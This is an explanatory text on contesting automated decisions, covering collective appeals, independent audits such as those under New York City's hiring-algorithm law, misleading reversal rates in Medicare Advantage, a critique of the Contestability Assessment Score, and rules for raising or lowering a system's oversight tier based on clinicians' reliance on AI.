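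Better preparation can prevent most appeals but save only a small share of the time spent on them. Suppose 60% of appeals concern wrong data and take 15 minutes each, while the other 40% are harder and take 90 minutes, which gives the same average of 45 minutes. If the agency prevented every appeal about wrong data by letting people check their data before the decision, it would save only 900 of the 4,500 hours, because the harder appeals would still take 3,600.

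Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may mean the system is faulty. The rise from 4% to 12% shows why the number alone is a poor guide. The agency should record what each appeal was about so it can tell whether a rise comes from a new fault or a better notice.

### When many people have the same complaint

If one fault causes 1,000 of those appeals, reviewing them separately takes 750 hours, and different reviewers may reach different answers. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, distinguishes individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those outside it. A collective challenge lets people pool their evidence and money, and can target the system instead of one result.

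Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined what happens when people make such demands. They drew on a public database of AI incidents, earlier studies and news reports to find 87 candidate disputes, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation or authority. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. They grouped the institutions' responses into six kinds:

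| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people had gained hours of home care, although nearly half had lost many |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust its internal procedures before they could go to court |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called the 2020 exam-grading system "robust" |
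| Keep the system secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm |

The last response is the greatest risk for an appeal system. People who complain may get relief while the faulty system keeps running, as happened with robodebt.

Pi and colleagues found that coalitions kept up pressure and made disputes more visible, but this was often not enough. Protests by Google employees did not end Project Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government, and São Paulo kept facial recognition in its metro despite organised opposition. Four other disputes, including the one over UK exam grades, ended within a year. In each, the harm was immediate, people could see who had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative,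 such as grades from teachers.

These findings can't show how often collective challenges succeed. The 43 cases are mostly prominent, and Pi and colleagues chose them for variety, so appeals that an organisation settled quietly are probably missing. Some of the disputes, such as one over building a data centre, have little in common with an appeal against a decision.

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, is closer to an ordinary appeal. Disabled people challenged cuts to their care budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state refused to disclose its formula, so they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They could show this without first proving a fault in the calculation. They won a replacement system in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary by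 the organisers of the 2024 US workshop, reports that a disabled woman described there how difficult it was to challenge the agency's decisions.

An organisation can handle shared complaints more easily by letting one representative appeal for a whole group and pausing the deadlines for everyone else affected. If the reviewer confirms the fault, the organisation should correct every decision the fault affected, including decisions about people who never appealed. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat implementation of the result as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. A settlement should therefore set a date for each correction and name someone outside the organisation to check that it has been made.

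## Arranging external audits and publishing the results of challenges

An organisation that promises corrections after an appeal needs someone outside it to check that it makes them and follows its other safeguards. External auditors can also look at cases that nobody appealed, where many uncorrected errors are likely to be. Between audits, published figures on challenges let patients, defendants, journalists and regulators do some of the checking themselves.

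### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An organisation that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems, and the auditor knows this while writing the report. In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company tries auditors until one gives the answer it wants.

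Some of the best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of the factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers tested the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. A smoke reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a reviewer was paying attention.

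For AI systems, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund to which all audited organisations contribute. The auditor should sell nothing else to the organisation and should be free to publish the findings without its permission. A public inspectorate can also do the audit itself, as the Dutch justice inspectorate did with OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending. If no regulator will appoint an auditor, a hospital could let a committee that includes patients choose one for a fixed term. This is weaker than appointment by a regulator, but better than letting the audited department choose, as Canada does with its peer reviewers.

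### What the auditor needs to see

An independent auditor can do little without access to the data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access as a common obstacle to audits, along with disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness to use. New York's law doesn't specify how much access an auditor must have. Most employers there lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the supplier's training data or how the software works. An organisation should therefore write the auditor's access into the contract before it buys a system.

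An auditor can compare error rates between groups using only past inputs and outputs. An auditor who can also enter invented cases can change one fact at a time and see how the output changes. Finding the cause of a fault, such as OxRec's swapped formulas, usually requires the code and its version history. Suppliers often object that access would expose trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like over a remote connection, without receiving the model itself.

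Auditors should examine the whole decision process, including the model. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules leave open whether an audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole process. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9. Recruiters then interview 40% of the men who passed and 34% of the women, a ratio of 0.85. Overall, 20% of men and 15.3% of women get an interview, a ratio of about 0.77, so an audit of the tool alone would miss most of the gap between men and women.

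| What the auditor examines | Records and access needed | Faults this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Past inputs and outputs, a test copy, code and version history | Wrong results, differences between groups, departures from the design |
| The human reviewers | First judgements, time stamps, results of planted-error tests, private interviews | Reviewers who adopt nearly every output or are afraid to reject one |
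| The appeal process | Notices, waiting times, files of successful, failed and abandoned appeals | People who gave up, similar cases with different answers, faults corrected for one person only |

Private interviews matter because a reviewer who fears a reprimand for overriding the AI won't say so in front of a manager. Abandoned appeals are also worth reading because they may be the only sign that applicants could not complete a form. Auditors can go beyond a legal minimum if their criteria allow it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for instance, adds governance and risk assessment to the group comparisons that New York requires.

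Depth and frequency should rise with the tier. The intervals below are illustrative, like the tiers themselves:

| Tier | External audit | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None on a schedule; the organisation keeps logs in case a regulator asks | None required |
| 2 | Only if complaints point to a shared fault | None required; the organisation counts challenges for its own use |
| 3 | Every two years: the model's results, a sample of reviewed cases and a sample of appeals | The minimum figures below, once a year |
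| 4 | Before launch, after every major change and at least once a year: also the code, planted faults and interviews | The minimum figures every three months, the audit report, and any suspension of the system |

Scheduled audits alone are not enough for a Tier 4 system. If the developer replaces the model in March, an audit from January covers a model that is no longer in use.

### What happened to New York City's audit law

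New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

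About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

Some of the 95% of these employers with no visible report may be exempt, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they rely on the tool that heavily, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite answers. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the company is exempt or in breach, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If the law required employers to support a claimed exemption with evidence, such as a switch rate, an inspector could check the claim.

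The reports that employers post are probably the favourable ones. In the first batch, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the same project, gives a likely reason: a report that shows bias could attract a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to break the audit law. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. At a 3% chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be only about $16,000.

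Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Many of the ratios also depend on applicants whose race or sex was not recorded, as happened in 83% of the audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing records, and found that 70% of the ratios could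 have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. A few audits reflected real hiring even less, because the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

The city did little to find any of this out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also reports that the agency found one problem when it checked the published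 audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect much tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law by mid-2025, and none seems to have become public since.

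Somebody has to look for missing and faulty audits. Job applicants can hardly be expected to do it, because they rarely know which software rejected them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator keep all reports in one public place. Employers should also have to register the tools they consider exempt, with their reasons, so that an inspector can check some of them. The law should then state what an employer must do about a bad result, which New York's law does not. The city's experience can't show whether well-enforced audits would reduce discrimination, because nobody has measured that and the posted reports are too few and too selective to reveal a trend.

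### The figures to publish

An organisation in Tier 3 or 4 should publish at least these figures, with definitions that stay the same from year to year:

| Figure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Decisions | All decisions and all denials, split by the part AI played |
| Challenges | Those received, withdrawn, turned away without review and still open |
| Reversals | Full and partial, with the reason for each |
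| Time to resolution | The median, the slowest tenth and the age of open cases |
| Breakdown by group | The figures above for each group of people the system affects |
| Changes to the system | Each fault found, the date of its repair and the number of past decisions corrected |

Offices should report open cases separately because average resolution times can leave them out. Suppose an office receives 100 appeals, settles the 60 easy ones in ten days each and leaves the other 40 untouched for 200 days. It can truthfully report a median resolution time of ten days for resolved cases.

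The breakdown by group can reveal people who are not filing appeals. If speakers of two languages receive similar numbers of denials but one group files ten times as many appeals, the notices may be available in only one language. The figure most likely to be missing is the number of changes made to the system in response to challenges, which readers need to distinguish a working process from a repeat of robodebt.

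### Why a high reversal rate can mislead

The reversal rate, or the share of challenged decisions that are changed after review, is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Consider two systems that each issue 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Challenges | 100 | 1,500 |
| Reversals | 80 | 600 |
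| Reversal rate | 80% | 40% |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 8% | 60% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 920 | 400 |

The last two rows assume that every reversal corrects an error. The two systems make equally many errors, and System A's appeals fix very few of them. Its 80% reversal rate is high because hardly anyone appeals, and those who do probably have the strongest cases or the best lawyers. System B has a lower rate because many more people appeal, including many whose denials were correct. System A's rate therefore doesn't prove that its decisions are terrible, as a newspaper might claim, or that appeals work, as the system's managers might.

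Applying System A's 80% reversal rate to all its denials would give an estimate of 8,000 errors, eight times the actual number. Reversals alone can show only the minimum number of errors, which is 80 for System A and 600 for System B. By that measure System B looks worse, although it serves people much better.

To estimate how many denials are wrong, the organisation has to review a random sample of all of them, including those that nobody challenged. Suppose reviewers examine 400 and find 40 errors, or 10%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or about 3 percentage points, so between 700 and 1,300 of the 10,000 denials are probably wrong. System A's 80 reversals then correct between 6% and 11% of its errors, and System B's 600 correct between 46% and 86%, so System B's appeal process clearly works better even with that uncertainty.

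Reviewing the sample takes 300 hours, at 45 minutes a file. An outside auditor should choose the files, because staff might leave out awkward ones. The sample should also include some approvals, because reviewers who know that every file is a denial may start to expect errors. People also rarely appeal decisions in their favour, so the figures on challenges will seldom include a patient whom software wrongly cleared or a dangerous defendant with a low risk score.

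A sample of 400 denials is too small to measure error rates precisely in small groups or to rule out rare errors. A group that makes up a tenth of the denials will contribute about 40 files, and a 10% error rate among them would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. An organisation that wants to compare groups needs a separate sample from each. If reviewers find no errors in the 400 denials, there could still be about 75 in the full 10,000.

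### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Appeals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, look a lot like System A's. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called *prior authorisation*. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023. Insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

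That comes to about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals, with about 2.8 million denials unchallenged. The 81.7% reversal rate doesn't measure how many of those unchallenged denials were wrong, for the same reason that System A's 80% doesn't.

For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The review found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if this were a simple random sample. A 13% error rate is far below the reversal rate, but it would still mean roughly 400,000 wrong denials in a year like 2023.

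Some of the 306,000 reversals may not have corrected an error. A doctor can win an appeal by sending a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly on the evidence it had. Counting every reversal as a correction could therefore overstate how many of these errors were put right, so the published figures should include the reason for each reversal.

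These figures aren't specific to AI, because they count denials whether a nurse, a doctor, a simple rule or a predictive model was behind them. A 2023 class action against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how easily a reversal rate can be mistaken for a program's error rate. The case concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleged that the program had a 90% error rate because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, the 90% describes a tiny and unusual minority of patients. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The program may well be bad, but measuring its error rate would require a random sample of the denials it influenced.

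For each denial, an insurer could record whether staff used no AI, the AI favoured denial, or the AI favoured approval but a person denied the request. An auditor could then sample each group separately and compare the error rates.

Federal rules do not yet require this. Under a 2024 rule on prior authorisation, Medicare Advantage insurers had to publish their first yearly figures, covering 2025, by 31 March 2026. They must list the services that need approval, excluding drugs. They must also give the percentages of requests they approved, denied, and approved after appeal, and the average and median time they took to decide.

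The rule doesn't require insurers to report the number of appeals, a breakdown by patient group or any information about AI. Without the number of appeals, the percentage of requests approved after an appeal is hard to interpret. Across the programme in 2023, that percentage would have been about 0.6% of all requests, which could come from 374,000 appeals with a success rate of 82% or 1.5 million with a rate of 20%. Insurers may also combine all services in one figure, so results for routine scans could hide a very poor record on nursing care.

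### A register that lists systems but not challenges

Governments have begun to publish lists of the AI systems they use, which is easier than publishing the results of challenges to those systems. Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies, and concluded that it offers "visibility without contestability".

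The entries include each system's purpose, developer, data sources and expected results. They contain much less about how staff are trained, how uncertain the outputs are or what officers do when they disagree with an output. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, and many are tools for translation, search or drafting that need few safeguards. But an internal system can still affect outsiders. Canada's border agency uses one called Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller could learn from the register that the system exists, but not how to dispute a false match.

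Some systems are hard to find. Chinook, a tool that immigration staff have used to process visa and permit applications, is not listed under that name, although lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years. Das and colleagues don't know whether the government left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, someone refused a visa would struggle to find it.

Das and colleagues read the register but did not examine the systems or interview the people who use them, so they may have missed safeguards that exist but aren't listed, such as the recourse that Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires. Their coding was also interpretive, and they settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed. Their main criticism still holds, because a person who looks up a system in the register needs to find out there how to challenge it. Each entry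 for a system that affects decisions about people could include a contact for appeals, the impact assessment and the figures on challenges.

The same pattern appears in the United States. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and analysed 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina must already record its own AI systems, but AI-specific ways to challenge and correct decisions are still only recommendations. The state instructs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the instructions expressly create no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified cannot use them to demand a notice. Such protections can also be withdrawn. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept the inventory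 of systems, appeals and human oversight.

### Whether to publish individual appeals

Yearly totals can show that a system has a problem without showing what it is. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. Abiri argues that people accept authority more readily when they can see that challenges are heard impartially and sometimes change the rules. This argument draws on research into how people respond to courts and officials, and nobody seems to have tested it on a register of AI appeals.

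The stronger argument for publishing the results of challenges is practical. Aisha's mortgage application, for example, failed because the bank's file still included a car loan she had paid off. If a register showed 40 successful appeals on the same ground in three months, the next applicant would know what to check. An adviser could ask the bank to correct every affected file at once, and a regulator would know where to send an auditor. Each entry would need only the type of decision, the ground of appeal, the outcome and any change to the system.

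Even short entries can identify people. In a small town, neighbours may recognise the wheelchair user who appealed a refusal of home care in May. An organisation can leave out personal details, group entries by quarter and hide small numbers, but it also has to prevent readers from working out the hidden numbers by subtraction. If a hospital reports 50 appeals, 47 of them from patients under 80, readers can work out that three came from older patients even if that figure is hidden. The hospital would have to merge age groups or combine several years. The public version can be less detailed because the auditor can still find faults in the full records.

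Publication also creates a reason to manipulate the figures. Suppose System B's managers are embarrassed by their 600 reversals. They could phone 500 of the people with the strongest cases, correct the decisions in their cases and never register the appeals. The published figures would then show 1,000 challenges and 100 reversals, a rate of 10%. Those 500 people would be no worse off, but the public would not see most of the errors. Managers could also make the appeal form longer or reward reviewers for upholding decisions, and both would do harm. To limit this, the organisation should count every decision it changes after a complaint as a reversal, however the complaint arrived. The auditor can compare the register with phone and email records to find missing cases.

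Applicants can exploit a register too. If a benefits agency publishes the exact threshold at which its software flags a claim for fraud, some people will claim just below it. The agency can publish the ground of a successful appeal, such as "income counted twice", without the threshold. The affected person may need more detail to prepare an appeal, and should get it privately. Abiri warns about appeals held only for show, and cites Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board has made those decisions more transparent, but it depends on Meta for data and for action on its rulings. A register run by the organisation it describes would have the same weakness, so the regulator should run it and decide what goes in.

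## Checking the safeguards and revising the tier

A yearly audit can't show an organisation whether its safeguards worked last month, or whether staff now rely on the AI more than they did when the organisation assigned the tier. Between audits, the organisation needs its own checks and a rule for changing the tier.

### The Contestability Assessment Score

Moreira and colleagues try to sum up a system's safeguards in one number. Their Contestability Assessment Score (CAS) runs from 0 to 1 and covers eight properties. The organisation answers a questionnaire that gives a mark for each property, and then calculates:

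CAS = sum of (weight × mark / maximum mark)

The table applies the formula to their hospital case, a deep learning system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays.

| Property | Weight | What earns full marks | Hospital's mark | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that people can understand directly | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | Users can object as well as experts | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
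| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed logs that outsiders can see | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard at all | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular improvement in response to feedback | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten features, such as free appeals and clear deadlines | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
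| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.551 |

The changes that Moreira and colleagues consider highly feasible would raise the score to 0.622. Using feedback to improve the model adds 0.050, and making challenges easier adds 0.021. The highly feasible changes include a formal appeal process, but the mark for openness stays at "experts only". With the harder changes, the score would reach 0.927.

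That last figure, 0.927, depends on an inconsistency. The paper gives the improved system half marks for openness but counts the full weight of 0.12. The total should be 0.867, unless the half mark is a misprint. The improved system also gets full marks for explainability, which requires a model that people can understand directly, but none of the recommendations would replace the deep learning model. Without those extra 0.15 points, the total is 0.717, or 0.777 if the half mark is a misprint.

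The paper's other two case studies contain larger errors. In each, the figures for the eight properties don't add up to the printed total:

| System | Now: printed / recomputed | Easier changes: printed / recomputed | Harder changes: printed / recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 0.551 / 0.551 | 0.622 / 0.622 | 0.927 / 0.867 |
| Loan applications | 0.44 / 0.513 | 0.62 / 0.801 | 0.85 / 0.960 |
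| News recommendations | 0.32 / 0.376 | 0.44 / 0.540 | 0.60 / 0.872 |

No corrected version seems to have appeared, and the errors change how the systems rank. In the printed totals, radiology and loans are tied after the easier changes, and radiology leads after the harder ones. In the recomputed totals, loans lead after both.

The marks are uncertain too, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the loan system's safeguards as minimal, with no guarantee against retaliation for people who appeal, but give them full marks because the scale has only "none" and "present". Their main text defines safeguards as protection for people who contest a decision, while the questionnaire asks about preventing harmful decisions. Two honest raters could therefore differ by 0.12 on the same system.

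### What a good score can hide

A system that nobody may challenge and nobody audits would still score 0.71 if it had full marks for everything else. It would lose 0.12 for openness, 0.07 for ease of contestation and 0.10 for auditing. The hospital scores lower, at 0.551, even though its clinicians can object and it audits itself.

Other weights would not solve the problem. Moreira and colleagues allow any weights that keep the properties in the same order of importance. The unchallengeable system would score lowest when all eight weights are nearly equal, at about 0.125 each, and its score would still be about 0.625.

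Explainability has by far the largest weight. A system scores 0.15 for explanations that software produces after the decision, more than the 0.12 for letting users object. It also scores 0.15 for generated text that sounds like a reason but has no connection to how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues found that common explanation methods have limited value for contesting a decision, so giving them this much weight seems hard to justify.

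Published appeal statistics are one of the ten features under ease of contestation, so they are worth 0.007. Even the worst possible explanations get twice that, 0.014, because users rate each of ten statements from 1 to 5, and strongly disagreeing with all ten still gives 10 marks out of 50.

Neither severity nor autonomy affects the score, so a news feed and a sentencing tool with the same marks get the same CAS.

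### Checking each minimum separately

Any score that adds up good and bad results can hide a serious failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) examines this problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual accuracy measures count wrong characters, so they treat a misread letter in a paragraph much like an error that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors, so that a good average cannot offset them. The organisation must set these limits before it sees any test results and allow for sampling error. Lonkar's proposal is theoretical and has not been tested on a real system.

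An organisation can check its tier in the same way, with a separate test for each minimum safeguard. These checks are illustrative:

| Tier | What to check | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs and error reports | Reproduce 20 randomly chosen decisions from the logs; send in a test report and see who answers |
| 2 | Notice, reasons and human review | Ask people who recently received a decision whether they knew that AI played a part; have a volunteer request a review by phone |
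| 3 | Override, audits and published totals | Plant errors in reviewers' work; confirm that the organisation fixed the faults in the last audit; compare the published totals with the appeal files |
| 4 | Real-time override or safe state, and the power to suspend | Run an unannounced, timed drill in a simulator; practise working without the system, with extra staff present |

Suppose the organisation requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of planted errors. Reviewers who catch 170 of 200, or 85%, pass. If they catch 17 of 20, the rate is the same, but the organisation needs to run more tests because such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

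A system that fails any of these checks doesn't meet its tier, however high its CAS. The improved radiology system would fail at Tier 3 despite its score of 0.927, because nobody could override its output before it took effect.

The score is more useful for comparing two versions of one system that both pass every check. Suppose version A of a bank's loan system scores 0.70 and version B scores 0.76. The bank has some reason to prefer B, but it should look at the separate marks first. The extra 0.06 could come from letting applicants object, not only experts, or from five more marks for logging. Applicants would probably care much more about being able to object.

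### What should trigger a new rating

A system can pass every check for its tier even if that tier has become too low. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall in the top two impact levels.

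It is often unclear which changes are big enough to matter. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, asked clinicians, companies and researchers about this in February 2026. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* summarises their views, which are not the regulator's policy. Participants agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant, and many thought the same of giving a professional's tool to the public. They also thought a change was more likely to be significant if it reduced human oversight. Even a new screen layout can matter, for instance if it moves a decimal point. Participants strongly agreed that small updates can add up to a large change, but they did not agree on when those updates should trigger a reassessment.

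An organisation should rate the system again after any change to the model, the people it affects, the people who use it or the amount of human checking. This low threshold is practical because a new rating usually costs far less than a new regulatory approval.

Reliance and severity can also change while the software stays the same. No regulator seems to have set thresholds for the three signs below, so the figures are only examples.

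A rising switch rate is the most direct sign of growing reliance. It means that people more often give up their first judgement when the AI disagrees. The organisation should rate the system again when the margin of error around the latest switch rate reaches into a higher band.

A cluster of successful appeals may mean that one fault affects many people, which can raise the severity rating. Suppose an appeals office grants an average of two appeals a month because the software counted someone's income twice. If these appeals are independent, seven or more in a month would happen by chance about once in 220 months. But an office that tracks 50 such grounds, each with the same average, would see a cluster that large on one of them every four or five months. A cluster should therefore prompt an investigation, and the tier should change only if the office finds a shared fault.

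Staff may also lose the ability to do the task unaided. If their work on days without AI falls below the normal standard for the job, reliance is high regardless of the switch rate. A department can lose a skill even if no individual gets worse, because people who have always worked with AI gradually replace those who learned the job without it.

### A move from Tier 3 to Tier 4

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding on brain scans. A missed bleed can kill, so the AI's errors are severe. Doctors record their own reading before they see the AI output. In the first three months, they disagree with the AI 200 times and switch to its answer in 120 of those cases. This 60% switch rate means medium reliance, which puts the system in Tier 3.

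Later in the year, the doctors switch in 170 of 200 disagreements, or 85%. The margin of error puts the rate between about 79% and 89%, entirely above the illustrative 75% boundary. Reliance is now high, so the system belongs in Tier 4.

The doctors may have good reason to switch to the AI's answer more often, because the AI may have improved. Even then, almost as many AI errors can reach patients as before, and the doctors can catch far fewer of them. Suppose the AI was originally wrong on 2% of 10,000 scans, and the doctors' own first readings of those 200 scans were correct. If they switched 60% of the time, they adopted 120 of the errors and caught 80. A better model that is wrong on 1.4% of scans makes 140 errors. If the doctors switch 85% of the time, they adopt 119 and catch 21. Patients may still benefit, because the doctors also adopt more of the AI's correct answers.

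Any doctor, auditor or appeals officer should be able to request a new rating. Someone independent of the system, such as the head of a patient safety committee, should decide on the request and have the power to suspend the system. The hospital should name that person when it first assigns a tier. If it waits until a system reaches Tier 4, it will have to argue about who has this authority when it already needs a decision.

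The hospital should treat the system as Tier 4 as soon as the new figures arrive, but it may need months to build and test the extra safeguards. In the meantime, a second doctor who hasn't seen the AI output could read every scan on which the first doctor switched. At five minutes a scan, 170 scans would take about 14 hours over three months. The second reading has to happen before treatment, so the hospital needs somebody available at night too. It should also postpone optional updates, because they would make the figures harder to interpret.

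Switching the AI off at once could harm patients if it finds bleeds that tired doctors miss. But the temporary arrangement needs an end date, perhaps three months away. If the Tier 4 safeguards aren't ready by then, the hospital should suspend the system or limit it to scans that two doctors read independently.

### When a tier may be lowered

A good safety record is a poor reason to lower a tier, because the record may depend on the safeguards. If a hospital removes an override because doctors have caught every serious error, no one will be able to catch the next one. Under a similar principle from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department can't change its impact level by adopting the safeguards required at that level. Only a new assessment can change it. However, a new assessment can still deduct 15% from the score for good mitigation, which weakens the principle.

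A tier should go down only when reliance or severity has fallen. For example, severity might fall because the hospital stops using the software for emergencies, and reliance might fall because doctors get more time for each scan.

Lowering a tier should require stronger evidence than raising it. Otherwise a system with a switch rate near 75% could change tiers every few months. Before lowering a tier, the hospital could require two consecutive six-month periods in which the switch rate's whole margin of error is below 75%. With 200 disagreements in each period, a switch rate of 65% would qualify because its margin runs from about 58% to 71%, but a rate of 70% would not because its margin reaches 76%.

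An outside auditor should confirm the figures, since the hospital saves money if the tier falls. Managers could lower the switch rate by telling doctors to reject more AI outputs, so the auditor should also check that diagnoses haven't become less accurate. The hospital can then withdraw the extra safeguards one at a time and restore them if the switch rate rises again.

### Regulators' rules for planned changes to medical AI

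Medical device regulators have a similar problem. A manufacturer may want to update its software every few months, but each significant change can require a new authorisation. One answer is a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the regulator approves them in advance.

The United States has gone furthest with these plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that a 2022 law explicitly authorised the FDA to accept them. Under the FDA's final but non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. It can then make those changes without a new application for each.

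*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which the international regulators' forum IMDRF completed in August, gives more detail on the limits. Every change must stay within the software's original intended use and meet numerical criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. The manufacturer must have a way to stop any change that fails. Revising the plan will probably require a new authorisation. The document creates no legal duties, and some countries don't accept such plans.

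IMDRF also expects updated software to keep meeting the performance requirements of the version the regulator authorised. Suppose the original finds 95% of cases of a disease, and each update is allowed to find up to one percentage point less than the previous version. After five updates the software could find only 90%, doubling the number of missed cases. If the manufacturer instead compares each update with the original, the software cannot fall below 94%.

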